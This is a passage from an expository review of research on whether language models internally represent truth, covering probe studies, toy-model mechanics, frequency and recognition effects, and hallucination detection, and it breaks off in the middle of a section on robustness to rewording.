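Joshi and colleagues point out that "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, so part of the improvement may come from the model learning to answer "no". On 83 questions from a different collection of misconceptions, truthful training raised the share of truthful answers only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Untruthful training still had a large effect, cutting the share to 31%.

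Joshi and colleagues built a small training text out of equations to test whether the grouping of authors matters. Each line names an author and gives an equation with an invented operator. Every operator has two meanings, one of which the researchers picked at random as the true one. If the true meaning is addition and the false one is subtraction, a truthful author will usually give 5 as the result for 3 and 2, while an untruthful author will usually give 1.

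Joshi and colleagues trained small four-layer models on two versions of the text. In the first, authors A and B use the true meaning of every operator at least 80% of the time, and C and D use it at most 20% of the time. In the second, each author is truthful about a different set of operators, so no group is generally truthful. They then fitted probes at the equals sign on half the operators and tested them on the other half. The probes predicted truthful answers better when the text contained a truthful group, and their results varied widely when it didn't.

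The group also affected what the models wrote. In a related experiment, some authors appeared in training with only three of four operators. If an author had been truthful on those three, the model gave the true answer on the fourth when there was a truthful group. Without the group, it tended to give the false answer, because the most similar author in the training text was untruthful about that operator.

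Probes on the last layer could decode both the true and the false answer, whoever the author was. Accuracy was 92% to 100% for the true answer and 79% to 96% for the false one, compared with less than 50% for the answer to an unrelated operation. The model apparently computes both answers and then outputs the one that fits the author.

When there are two truthful and two untruthful authors, true and false answers are about equally common, so the probes cannot be detecting how frequent an answer is. But one group counts as truthful only because the experimenters labeled it that way. If they had swapped the two meanings of every operator, the text would have had the same structure. The model can learn that the authors fall into two groups that disagree, but nothing in its training shows which group is right.

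In real text, the groups also differ in style, so a persona signal might partly reflect how formal the writing is. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) found in *Formality is Favored* that models trained on conflicting biographies of invented people favor the newspaper-style version over the novelistic one. They also found that this preference reverses if the novelistic versions agree with most of the other data.

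### What a model gains by tracking truth

Ravfogel and colleagues show that a truth signal can arise without differences in style. Their truth co-occurrence hypothesis is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to add that the Earth is flat.

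Their evidence comes from *MAVEN-Fact* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024), a collection of articles in which annotators labelled each mention of an event by whether it happened. Of the 71,274 mentions with a definite label, 2.09% are "certain-false". If these were scattered at random, the probability that two mentions from the same article are both certain-false would be 0.0209², or 0.00044. The actual probability is 0.0009, about twice as high.

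This is weaker support than it looks, because the annotators judged only from the text, and "certain-false" means that the text presents the event as not having happened. In "The army did not surrender", the surrender is certain-false, but the sentence may well be true. Denied events therefore cluster in these articles. False claims could plausibly cluster in the same way, but these figures do not show it.

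Ravfogel and colleagues then work out what a model would gain if the hypothesis held. Their artificial training text consists of four-token passages, each with a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute. A proportion $\rho$ of the passages are true, meaning that both attributes are correct. If the attributes are capitals, "France Paris Japan Tokyo" is a true passage. In a false passage, both attributes are random picks from the whole list, as in "France Lima Japan Oslo".

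Training lowers a quantity called the loss. For each token, the loss is $-\log_2$ of the probability the model gave it, measured in bits. A token given a probability of 1 has a loss of 0 bits, one given 1/2 has a loss of 1 bit, and one given 1/512 has a loss of 9 bits.

Consider the last token of a passage, and suppose that the model has memorized every correct attribute and that there are 512 attributes in all. If it keeps track of whether the first attribute was correct, it can give the correct attribute a probability of about 1 in a true passage, at almost no cost. In a false passage, it can do no better than 1/512 for each attribute, which costs 9 bits. A model that does not keep track has to use the same probabilities in both cases: about $\rho$ for the correct attribute and $(1-\rho)/512$ for each of the others. It therefore pays an extra $-\log_2\rho$ bits in true passages and an extra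 $-\log_2(1-\rho)$ bits in false ones. The average extra cost is

$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho-(1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

which is the binary entropy of $\rho$. (The result is exact only in the limit of infinitely many attributes, because a random pick is occasionally correct.)

| Share of true passages | Saved per true passage | Saved per false passage | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
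| 0.9 | 0.15 bits | 3.3 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 0.99 | 0.014 bits | 6.6 bits | 0.08 bits |
| 0.999 | 0.0014 bits | 10 bits | 0.01 bits |

The saving is largest when half the passages are true. When 99% are true, it shrinks to about 0.08 bits. Most of that comes from the rare false passages, where a model that doesn't track truth makes confident, wrong predictions.

### How a match becomes a direction

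To see how a model might compute such a signal, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a model with a single layer, in which each token has its own separate coordinates. At each position, the layer averages contributions from the tokens so far and adds the result to the position's vector. After training, a subject contributes its memorized attribute as a prediction and subtracts a marker for itself. An attribute contributes a marker for the subject it belongs to and subtracts itself as a prediction. With all the strengths set to 1 for simplicity, this gives:

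| Passage begins | Contribution of "France" | Contribution of the capital | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| "France Paris" | + predict Paris, − France | − predict Paris, + France | nothing |
| "France Lima" | + predict Paris, − France | − predict Lima, + Peru | four terms left over |

The model in effect compares the attribute it retrieves from its weights with the one in the text. If the two match, their contributions cancel; otherwise, the vector at that position ends up longer.

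A linear probe cannot detect this yet. The vectors for "France Paris" and "Peru Lima" add up to the same total as those for "France Lima" and "Peru Paris", because both pairs contain the same four tokens. A linear probe scores each passage by a weighted sum of its activations, so the two true passages get the same total score as the two false ones. The probe therefore cannot put both true passages above a cut-off and both false ones below it.

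The model's next step, normalization, makes the difference linear. Language models routinely normalize their activations, which here means dividing the vector by its length. Besides the contributions in the table, the vector has entries of 1 for the current token and for its position. After "France Paris" these are the only nonzero entries, so the length is $\sqrt{2}$. After "France Lima" there are also four entries of size 1/2, because the layer averages over two tokens, so the length is $\sqrt{2+4\times\tfrac14}=\sqrt{3}$. Dividing by the length changes the position entry from 1 to $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, in the true passage and to $1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.58, in the false one. A probe can then separate true from false using the position entry alone, whatever the country.

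Normalization also affects how confident the model's predictions are. When "Japan" follows "France Paris", the vector contains little besides the prediction of Tokyo, so normalization makes that prediction relatively strong. When "Japan" follows "France Lima", the vector also contains a leftover prediction of Paris, which is as strong as the prediction of Tokyo. This makes the vector longer, so normalization shrinks both predictions. The model then spreads its probability more widely, which lowers its loss in false passages.

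### Memorization first, truth later

Ravfogel and colleagues also trained a less restricted one-layer model, which had to learn how to represent tokens and which earlier tokens to use. The training data covered 512 subjects and 512 attributes, and 99% of the passages were true. Within about 1,000 batches of 128 passages, the model had memorized the correct attributes and predicted them with near certainty, even in false passages. The truth signal appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, or nearly a million passages. At about the same time, the model became less confident in the correct attribute when the passage had begun with a false one. As in the simpler model, a linear probe could separate true from false only after normalization.

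The signal appeared later when a higher share of passages were true, as expected, since tracking truth then helps prediction less. It still appeared with 99.9% true passages but not with 100%, where tracking truth doesn't help prediction. The more restricted model developed the signal even at 100%, so better prediction does not fully explain it. Ravfogel and colleagues trained models with two to nine layers on pairs of English sentences that were either both true or both false, and these models went through the same phases.

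They looked for these phases in a model trained on ordinary web text by testing versions of Pythia-6.9B saved at different points in its training. They gave each version passages that began with either true or false statements, then measured how often it completed a fact correctly and how well a probe could tell the two kinds of passage apart.

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | AUC of the probe |
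|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.75 |
| 80,000 | 82% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 |

Memorization jumps early and then levels off, as in the smaller models. The truth signal grows more gradually and starts to rise before memorization has levelled off, perhaps because training keeps introducing new facts. Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that normalization creates the signal in Pythia, where the signal builds up over many layers. Predicting text can produce a truth direction, as it did in the one-layer model, but large models probably compute theirs differently.

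The broader hypothesis also predicts that false statements will make a model less confident in the correct answer to a later, unrelated question. Ravfogel and colleagues found this effect in Llama-3-8B. They gave it three sentences about which languages people speak, and the probability of the correct answer in the third was 4.55 times lower when the first two were false than when they were true.

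They then added the difference between the average activations of true and false statements at layer 11. This usually raised the probability of the correct answer, even after false sentences, which suggests that the truth direction plays some part in the effect. The result does not show why the model learned to respond this way, because a model that infers an unreliable author would react the same way as one that has learned that false claims tend to appear together.

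### What "true" means in the one-layer model

Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that the "true" attribute in this artificial text is the one that most often follows a given subject. If most training passages had paired France with Lima, the model would have memorized Lima, and "France Paris" would have produced the mismatch.

The signal is therefore built from frequency, but it does not measure how frequent a claim is. Suppose the training text places Paris in France a million times and the village of Hunstanworth in County Durham ten times, and hardly ever places either anywhere else. A corpus-frequency detector would score the claim about Paris far higher, but if a model had memorized both facts, both claims would match its predictions. The match depends on how often an attribute follows its subject compared with the alternatives, not on how often the claim appears overall. Frequency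 determines which attribute the model predicts. The signal records whether the text matched that prediction, and the model uses this record to adjust its predictions about other subjects.

A signal of this kind would correctly classify well-known facts, memorized obscure facts and invented falsehoods, but it would misclassify popular misconceptions that appear more often than the truth in the training text. On a test with equal numbers of all four, its AUC would be 0.75, the same as for the detector described earlier that mixes truth with a larger amount of familiarity. The two would make different mistakes, because the mixed detector ranks every misconception above every obscure fact, while this signal does not separate the two groups.

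The correct attribute can be the most frequent one even when most passages are false. If only 10% of passages were true and there were 512 attributes, the correct attribute would still follow its subject about 10% of the time, compared with 0.18% for any particular wrong one. This happens because the errors are random and rarely match. If every false passage gave the same wrong capital for France, that capital would appear more often than Paris once most passages were false.

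### When correct and incorrect answers are equally frequent

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested this by training models on mathematics problems that each appear once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. Neither kind of solution has an advantage in frequency or format. The 5,000 problems cover arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, with solutions written out step by step.

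In one condition, the errors are random. For example, the correct solution to one problem simplifies $6x + 15 - 4x$ to $2x + 15$, while the incorrect one might give $2x + 11$. In the other condition, the errors are coherent, meaning they follow one false rule for each type of problem, such as always expanding $a(b+c)$ to $ab+c$ instead of $ab+ac$.

Krestnikov shows that when errors are random, it is misleading to measure a model's preference by checking whether it gives the correct solution a higher probability than an incorrect one. Suppose a problem has 12 possible errors, and a model has learned only that half of all solutions are correct. It gives the correct solution a probability of 1/2 and each error 1/24. The correct solution is 12 times as probable as any single error, although the model gives the errors combined the same probability as the correct solution.

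Krestnikov therefore adds up the probabilities of all the errors that the program generating the problems could have produced:

$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct})+\sum_i P(\text{error}_i)}$$

A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training text scores 50%, no matter how many errors are possible. A higher score means training favored the correct solution for some reason other than its frequency.

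| Model size (parameters) | Random errors: correct solution beats one error | Random errors: share | Coherent errors: share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 72% | 18.6% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 84% | 31.6% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 89% | 44.1% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 87% | 59.0% | 49.3% |

(The figures for coherent errors cover only problems whose two solutions are equally long, because shorter text tends to get a higher probability.)

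With random errors, the largest of these models puts 59% of the probability on the correct solution, a real preference but a much smaller one than its 87% of pairwise wins suggests. Small models spread some probability over solutions absent from their training text, and all of it counts against the correct one, so their low shares do not mean that they favor errors. In a related test with no errors in the training text, where the share should have been 100%, a 3.5-million-parameter model scored only 64%, while an 86-million-parameter model scored 99.7%. On another set of problems, where each appeared with either a correct or an incorrect solution, models with at least 12 million parameters showed the preference, and the share again reached 59% at 86 million.

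With coherent errors, the share stays close to 50% at every size. The pattern also holds in larger models with a different design (418 million to 3.08 billion parameters), where the share is 54% to 57% for random errors and 49% to 51% for coherent ones. Similarly, when Krestnikov replaced every "France" with "Japan" and every "Paris" with "Tokyo" in half of the Wikipedia paragraphs used for training, the models did not favor the real versions.

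When coherent errors outnumber correct solutions, the smallest model usually prefers the false answer. It did so in 72% of pairs when 60% of solutions used the false rule, and in 90% when 80% did. Random errors mislead models less, even when they outnumber correct solutions. With four different random errors for each correct solution, a model that reproduced the frequencies would choose the correct answer 20% of the time, but an 86-million-parameter model chose it 36% of the time.

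Krestnikov originally attributed the preference for correct solutions to compression, because one rule takes less space to store than thousands of unrelated errors. On this account, the more complicated a false system is, the more probability should shift from it to the truth. Two experiments designed to confirm this prediction did not. In one, going from one false rule to two raised the pairwise score from 47% to 79%, but the share barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. Despite the paper's title, Krestnikov now treats compression only as an interpretation.

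The predictability of the errors does seem to matter. In a further experiment, the last digit of a number in the problem determined which of ten fixed amounts was added to the correct product. The larger models could learn this pattern, and the correct solution's share fell to between 43% and 45%. The lower share may reflect weaker arithmetic rather than a preference for the errors, since these models still favored the correct solution over the specific error used in the training text.

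Coherent errors do about as well as the truth, with one exception. When a false rule always added the same amount to the first multiplication and left the rest of the solution correct, the correct solution had the larger share at every model size, including 56% at 86 million parameters. Some coherent falsehoods may therefore be easier to filter out than others, though Krestnikov has no explanation for this result.

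### What this means for popular misconceptions

Krestnikov measured models' predictions, not their activations, so the experiments do not directly show what happens to a truth signal. But they suggest when a comparison like the one-layer model's, between what the model reads and what it recalls, could separate right answers from wrong ones. If wrong answers are scattered, the model recalls the correct answer more strongly, so an error does not match what it recalls. If the wrong answers all follow one rule and are as common as the right ones, the model recalls both about equally, and the comparison no longer separates them.

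Many popular misconceptions are coherent in this way. People who believe the Great Wall is visible from the Moon all make the same mistake, whereas people who misremember a phone number make different ones. A model might still learn to associate a shared misconception with unreliable passages if the people who repeat it also make other mistakes, as both the persona account and the co-occurrence hypothesis allow. This would not work for a misconception that careful writers share.

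Large models sometimes distinguish what is true from what only sounds true. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested saved versions of OLMo3, whose developers publish its training text and many intermediate versions. They gave the model labelled examples that are obviously true or false, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. Then they asked it to label common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. A model that relies on how true a claim sounds will do badly on these.

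Performance on this test rose and fell sharply between nearby points in training, even though results on standard tests stayed stable. Wen and colleagues found similar swings on other tasks where a shallow pattern conflicts with the correct answer. On one arithmetic task, the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 81% to 0% and rose back to 82% within about 40 billion tokens of training, a small part of the trillions it was trained on. They propose that general and shallow ways of computing an answer compete for limited capacity in the model, and that the most recent training text may determine which one the model uses.

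The truth signal could persist through the swings. The labelled examples fit two rules equally well, one based on truth and one based on what sounds true, so a model could represent both throughout training and change only which one it applies. To test this, researchers would have to probe the activations of the same saved versions on the same misconceptions.

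## Signals of recognition and recall inside the model

The one-layer model that Ravfogel and colleagues studied detects a false claim because the claim doesn't match the attribute the model has memorized for the subject. To separate true from false in this way, a model must recognize the subject and recall something about it. If it recalls nothing about Hunstanworth, for example, it has nothing to compare with a claim about that subject. A model's activations carry signals of both recognition and recall, and a probe intended to find truth may pick up either one.

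Recall depends heavily on how often a fact appears in the training data. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a quiz question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. To test whether the documents caused the difference, they trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Its accuracy fell sharply on questions that had lost many documents. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for academic references on 24 topics. Among 16 of the models, model size and the number of scholarly works on the topic together explain 60% of the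 variation in accuracy. However, *LMEnt* (2025) reports that frequency does not by itself determine which facts a model learns and forgets.

Frequency can also cause errors. In *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, Kang and Choi (2023) prompted GPT-J-6B to complete a sentence about where Tim Mitchell was born. It answered London, which appears with his name in 246 training documents, rather than the correct answer, Detroit, which appears with his name in 19. In 38% of its errors, GPT-J's answer occurs with the subject more often than the correct answer does. In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang, Li and Wu treat knowing which words occur together and knowing the facts that connect them as different forms of knowledge, and argue that models are biased towards learning the first.

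### Features for known and unknown names

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that converts a model's activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero for any given text. It can approximately reconstruct the original activations from this list. Researchers call each number a feature and can often work out what it responds to by looking at the texts that activate it.

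In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to look for features that indicate whether a model recognizes a name. They asked two sizes of Gemma 2 for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. At the last token of the name, some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones, across all four types. One feature responds to "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and another to "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

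To find out whether the model uses these features, they tested the chat version of the smaller Gemma 2, which sometimes declines to answer when it lacks the information. They asked it about unknown names while adding a feature's direction to the residual stream, scaled to about twice the stream's usual length. With the unknown-name feature added, the model refused almost every time, and it even refused a question about a famous basketball player. With the known-name feature added, it refused slightly less often, and it made up an answer about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had otherwise declined to discuss. Removing the unknown-name direction from the model's weights reduced refusals much more. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B.

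Recognition also affects recall. When Gemma 2 completes a sentence about a player, components called attention heads copy information from the name to the position where the answer will go. These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-name feature reduces their attention even when the name is famous, which makes it harder for the model to retrieve the fact.

The known-name feature cannot be a truth signal, because it is active before there is a claim to judge. The activations at the last token of "Michael Jordan" are the same whether the sentence continues "was born in Brooklyn" or "was born in Boston", so a probe at that position would get an AUC of exactly 0.5 on pairs of true and false statements about the same subjects. But a model's own answers are not paired this way. Its right answers are mostly about names it recognizes, and many of its wrong answers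 are about names it doesn't, so a recognition signal would look like a truth signal on those answers.

Ferrando and colleagues also found a feature in an older Gemma chat model that predicts, before the model answers, whether its answer will be right, with an AUC of 0.73. In ordinary text, this feature responds to passages about undisclosed information, such as the cause of a fire still under investigation. It seems to represent missing information rather than falsehood.

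### Errors that draw on the subject

A model can also be wrong about a subject it recognizes. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, give the example of Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago". That association could help a model complete a sentence about where Obama studied, but it could also lead the model to give Chicago as his birthplace. If both answers come from the same association, the activations may not show which is wrong.

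They tested this with 12,293 prompts about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and birth dates, such as "The name of the father of [person] is". LLaMA-3-8B got 3,506 right and 8,787 wrong. To see how far each wrong answer depended on the person, they blocked attention to the person's name, so that later positions could not draw on it, and compared the model's predictions with and without the block. They measured the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two sets of probabilities $P$ and $Q$, this is

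$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\frac12\sum_i P_i\log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i}+\frac12\sum_i Q_i\log_2\frac{Q_i}{M_i},\qquad M_i=\frac{P_i+Q_i}{2}$$

The divergence is 0 if the block changes nothing and 1 if the two sets of predictions do not overlap. For example, if there are only two possible answers and the block lowers the probability of the model's answer from 0.8 to 0.1, the divergence is about 0.40. If the probability falls only from 0.55 to 0.5, the divergence is about 0.002.

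Cheang and colleagues called a wrong answer an associated hallucination if its divergence was above the average for right answers, and an unassociated one otherwise. (A "hallucination" is a fluent but false output.) LLaMA produced 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, because an error that depends moderately on the person, as many right answers do, counts as unassociated.

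Associated errors resemble right answers throughout the model. At the person's name, the activations are about as large for associated errors as for right answers, but about 5% smaller in the middle layers for unassociated errors. At the end of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, the activations for different right answers point in different directions by layer 25. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, is about 0.2, the same as for associated errors. The activations for unassociated errors stay more alike, at about 0.5, presumably because they depend more on the wording of the prompt and less on the person.

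Associated errors also make up a larger share of the errors about popular people (29%) than of those about obscure people (about 1%). Cheang and colleagues used Wikipedia page views to estimate how often each person appears in the training text. For the least viewed people, 5% of answers were right, 1% were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. For the most viewed, the figures were 52%, 14% and 34%.

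They then tested five ways of detecting errors, three of them probes on the model's internal states. These are the AUCs for LLaMA:

| Detector uses | Right answers against unassociated errors | Right answers against associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the person's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention to the person's name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Activations at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
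| Wikipedia page views | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Page views are nearly as accurate as the best probe on unassociated errors, although they contain no information about the answer. High accuracy on these errors is therefore weak evidence of a truth signal, because a detector that only recognized people's names would do almost as well.

On associated errors, page views and the probability of the answer predict correctness no better than guessing. The last-token probe reaches 0.69, so the activations contain some information about correctness that popularity does not capture. That information may not be about truth, however. For example, if the model answers questions about spouses more reliably than questions about birth dates, the probe could score higher just by detecting the type of question.

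Training a model to admit ignorance runs into the same difficulty. Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA to refuse questions on which it had made unassociated errors. It then refused 82% of new questions of that kind, but only 28% of those on which it had made associated errors, close to its 29.5% rate for questions it had answered correctly. When the model was trained on associated errors instead, its refusal rate for them rose only to 33%.

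Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, not whether its output is true. The results support this for factual truth, but leave open whether the model has a separate signal for what it believes. If it believes that Obama was born in Chicago, a perfect belief detector would classify that answer as true. The one-layer model's comparison would also miss the error, because an answer that comes from recall will match what the model recalls. A better test would use errors where the model has the right answer available but gives a different one.

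### Confidently wrong answers

Confidence is closely related to recall, because a strong association concentrates the model's probability on a few answers. Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate confidence from correctness in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* They gave models multiple-choice questions and measured how evenly each model spread its probability over the four options. They classed the quarter of answers with the most concentrated probability as confident and the quarter with the most even spread as uncertain.

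Then they used sparse autoencoders to make two comparisons. Features that are more active on uncertain right answers than on confident right ones respond to uncertainty. Features that are more active on confident wrong answers than on confident right ones respond to error. In Llama-3.1-8B, 700 features responded only to uncertainty, 255 only to error, and 102 to both.

Setting a single uncertainty feature near the end of the model to zero cut accuracy by as much as 10 percentage points, but doing the same to an error feature usually changed almost nothing. Some of the features that respond to both uncertainty and error seem to be harmful, because removing 55 of them together raised accuracy from 61.9% to 63.0% and made the model much more confident.

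The error features show that confident right and confident wrong answers differ inside the model, though the model seems to make little use of the difference. But which features count as error features depends heavily on how confidence is divided. When Patel and colleagues split answers at the median confidence instead of comparing the extremes, only 7.5% of Llama's error features still qualified, and most of the rest also responded to uncertainty. Just three of the features that respond to both error and uncertainty predicted whether an answer was correct with an AUC of about 0.79. A predictor of correctness can therefore perform well partly because it detects uncertainty.

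### Statements a model cannot place

The detectors described so far test a model's own answers. When a probe is applied to statements that someone else wrote, the model may have no information about whether they are true, but an ordinary truth probe can only label them true or false.

In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad add a third class, "neither", to true and false. They count a statement as true for a model if the model's knowledge supports it strongly enough, as false if that knowledge supports its negation strongly enough, and as neither if it sufficiently supports neither the statement nor its negation. Nobody can look up what a model knows, so they used statements with computer-generated names as examples of the third class. One is "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which names places that exist neither in the world nor in fiction.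 They wrote similar statements about drugs and word meanings.

They trained a probe for each of three classes (true, false and neither) to separate that class from the other two, then combined the scores into a probability for each class. The probes use every token in a statement, not just the last one. During training, only tokens in the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia", can count as carrying the signal.

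Across 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, two-way probes often classified statements about invented things as true or false with high confidence, even though Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad had adapted the probes to return "neither" when the evidence was unclear. The three-way probe did better, including on topics outside its training data.

They also tested whether the "true" direction affects what a model writes by pushing the activations along it just before the word that completes a statement. They then measured how much more the probability of the correct word changed than that of a random one. The standardized effect was 0.44 for the three-way probe, 0.41 for the method from *Truth is Universal* and 0.16 for the mean-difference probe. Marks and Tegmark had found the mean difference especially effective for changing how a model labels a finished statement, which is a different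 task from completing one.

The "neither" signal could be a truth signal, indicating that the model finds no support for or against the statement. It could also be a recognition signal, like the feature that responds to "Michael Joordan". The invented statements cannot distinguish these explanations, because every statement in the "neither" class has an unfamiliar subject.

### Invented names and well-known fiction

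Fiction helps to separate truth from familiarity. "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean" has a familiar subject, but Dies and colleagues classify it as neither true nor false of the real world. They compared such statements with invented ones in 21 models to see which kind more easily disrupts a model's judgements about real facts.

In the first experiment, each model judged whether a true statement was true, false or neither, then judged it again with 100 fictional or invented statements placed before the question. A retraction occurs when a model that first chose "true" no longer does. The table gives the median retraction rates across models.

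| Statements placed before the question | City locations | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Invented, with spelling patterns like those of real statements | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Invented, with spelling patterns like those of fictional statements | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Well-known fiction | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Well-known fiction, only what is true in the story | 0.17 | 0.29 |

After 100 statements about invented cities, the typical model withdrew about half of its correct judgements about real ones, compared with about a quarter after fictional statements. The pattern was weaker for drugs. Spelling does not explain the difference, since one set of invented statements had the same letter patterns as the fictional ones.

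In the second experiment, Dies and colleagues left the models' input unchanged and retrained a probe with either the fictional or the invented statements labelled as true. Retraining changed the probe's classification of very few real truths. The median retraction rate was below 0.02 for cities, 0.04 for drugs and 0.08 for word definitions, and the differences between the fictional and invented statements were small and less consistent.

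In the second experiment, the model never read the extra statements as context, so its activations for the real facts could not change, and only the probe's boundary could move. The results show that real truths are easy to keep on one side of a boundary. They don't show whether the model's internal judgement would stay the same after it read 100 strange sentences, so the gap between the experiments is not evidence of a stable inner belief beneath unstable answers.

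The first experiment also varied the familiarity of the surrounding text, not of the claims the model was judging. In an exploratory analysis, the retracted claims included rare or obscure concepts, such as ptomaine and nard, in 15 of the 21 models. This suggests that a model's judgement of a true claim is less stable when the claim is unfamiliar, although Dies and colleagues did not measure how often these concepts occur in the training text.

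### Knowledge and the shape of the truth signal

If a model stores the truth of familiar and unfamiliar facts differently, a single direction may work for one and not the other. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, examined this in 14 small models, using pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". For each pair, Vicidomini subtracted the activations of the false sentence from those of the true one to get a difference $\mathbf{d}_i$. The truth axis is the direction along which these differences are largest overall, which depends only on

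$$D^\top D=\sum_i \mathbf{d}_i\mathbf{d}_i^\top$$

Swapping the labels within a pair turns $\mathbf{d}_i$ into $-\mathbf{d}_i$ and leaves the sum unchanged. The method therefore requires pairing the sentences, but it needs the truth labels only to decide which end of the axis to call "true".

Vicidomini compared this axis with a probe free to use any combination of activations. The AUCs for Qwen2.5-1.5B were as follows.

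| Statements | Single axis | Full probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs of common facts | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.051 |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact, many of them obscure | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact and TruthfulQA | 0.638 | 0.841 | 0.203 |

The model correctly completed 32% of a sample of CounterFact statements. Both methods do worse on CounterFact than on common facts, as expected if the model has learned fewer of the CounterFact facts. Vicidomini also argues that the gap between the methods grows when a model has learned less, because the truth of facts it hasn't learned is spread over many directions. The evidence for this is thin, since the first two gaps are nearly equal and Vicidomini attributes the third mainly to the mixture of material.

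The comparison between models does not settle the question either. Vicidomini reports that within each family, the gap shrinks as the share of known facts rises. This is true of the two Llama models, where the gap falls from 0.141 to 0.118 as the share rises from 36% to 42%, and roughly true of the Qwen models. But in the two Granite models the gap grows slightly, from 0.144 to 0.150, as the share rises from 26% to 34%. Of the two Gemma models, the one with the slightly higher share has by far the larger gap, 0.098 against 0.007. The full probe's accuracy follows the share of known facts more consistently, rising with it in the Llama, Granite and Qwen families.

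When Vicidomini fitted an axis to affirmative statements in Qwen2.5-1.5B, it had an AUC of 0.981 on other affirmative statements but only 0.079 on negated ones. It behaves much like the direction $\mathbf{t}_P$, which sorts statements by whether the claim without the "not" is true. The accuracy that rises with knowledge may therefore reflect how strongly a model associates a subject with the right answer, rather than a separate judgement of truth.

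### The missing cell

The four cells introduced earlier crossed truth with how often a claim appears in the corpus. If the grouping uses the subject's familiarity instead of the claim's frequency, the answers that Cheang and colleagues collected are spread very unevenly across the cells.

| | Popular person | Obscure person |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | 52% of answers | 5% of answers |
| **Wrong answer** | 48%, including most of the associated errors | 95%, nearly all unassociated errors |

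Comparing right answers with unassociated errors mostly compares the top left cell with the bottom right one, so truth and recognition change together. Comparing right answers with associated errors mostly stays within the left column, which keeps the subject's familiarity roughly constant. In this second comparison, the best AUC falls from 0.93 to 0.69.

Associated errors differ from popular misconceptions because the person is familiar, but the false claim may appear nowhere in the training text. Cheang and colleagues estimated how often people appear in that text, but not how often the wrong answers appear with them.

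The top right cell is nearly empty because a model rarely gives right answers about people it does not recognize. Researchers can fill it by writing the statements themselves, as Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad did with little-known towns and drugs, but they would also have to sort the statements by how familiar each model is with them. The most useful cases would be obscure facts that a model can still recall, each paired with a false version about the same subject. A truth signal should be higher for the true version, while a signal that tracks only recognition of the subject would be equally low for both.

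## Whether truth signals survive unfamiliar wording and other kinds of task

Even a common claim about a famous subject can be worded in an unfamiliar way. "The capital of France is Paris" stays true when someone misspells it, translates it or changes the word order. A truth signal should survive such changes as long as the model still understands the sentence, whereas a signal of familiar wording should weaken. Haller and colleagues tested this on ten models from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families.

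### The same facts in unfamiliar wording

The researchers used Azaria and Mitchell's statements and three sets of questions: MMLU, which covers 57 school and professional subjects; OpenBookQA, which often requires some reasoning; and TruthfulQA. They joined each question to a right or wrong answer and altered the text in five ways.

| Change | How they made it |
|---|---|
| Typos | One to five random character edits |
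| Punctuation noise | A stray mark every 25 characters, rising to one every 5 |
| Odd word order | Clauses rearranged to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars* ("Much to learn, you still have.") |
| Translation | Machine translation into French or Spanish |
| Negation | A "not" added and the truth label reversed |

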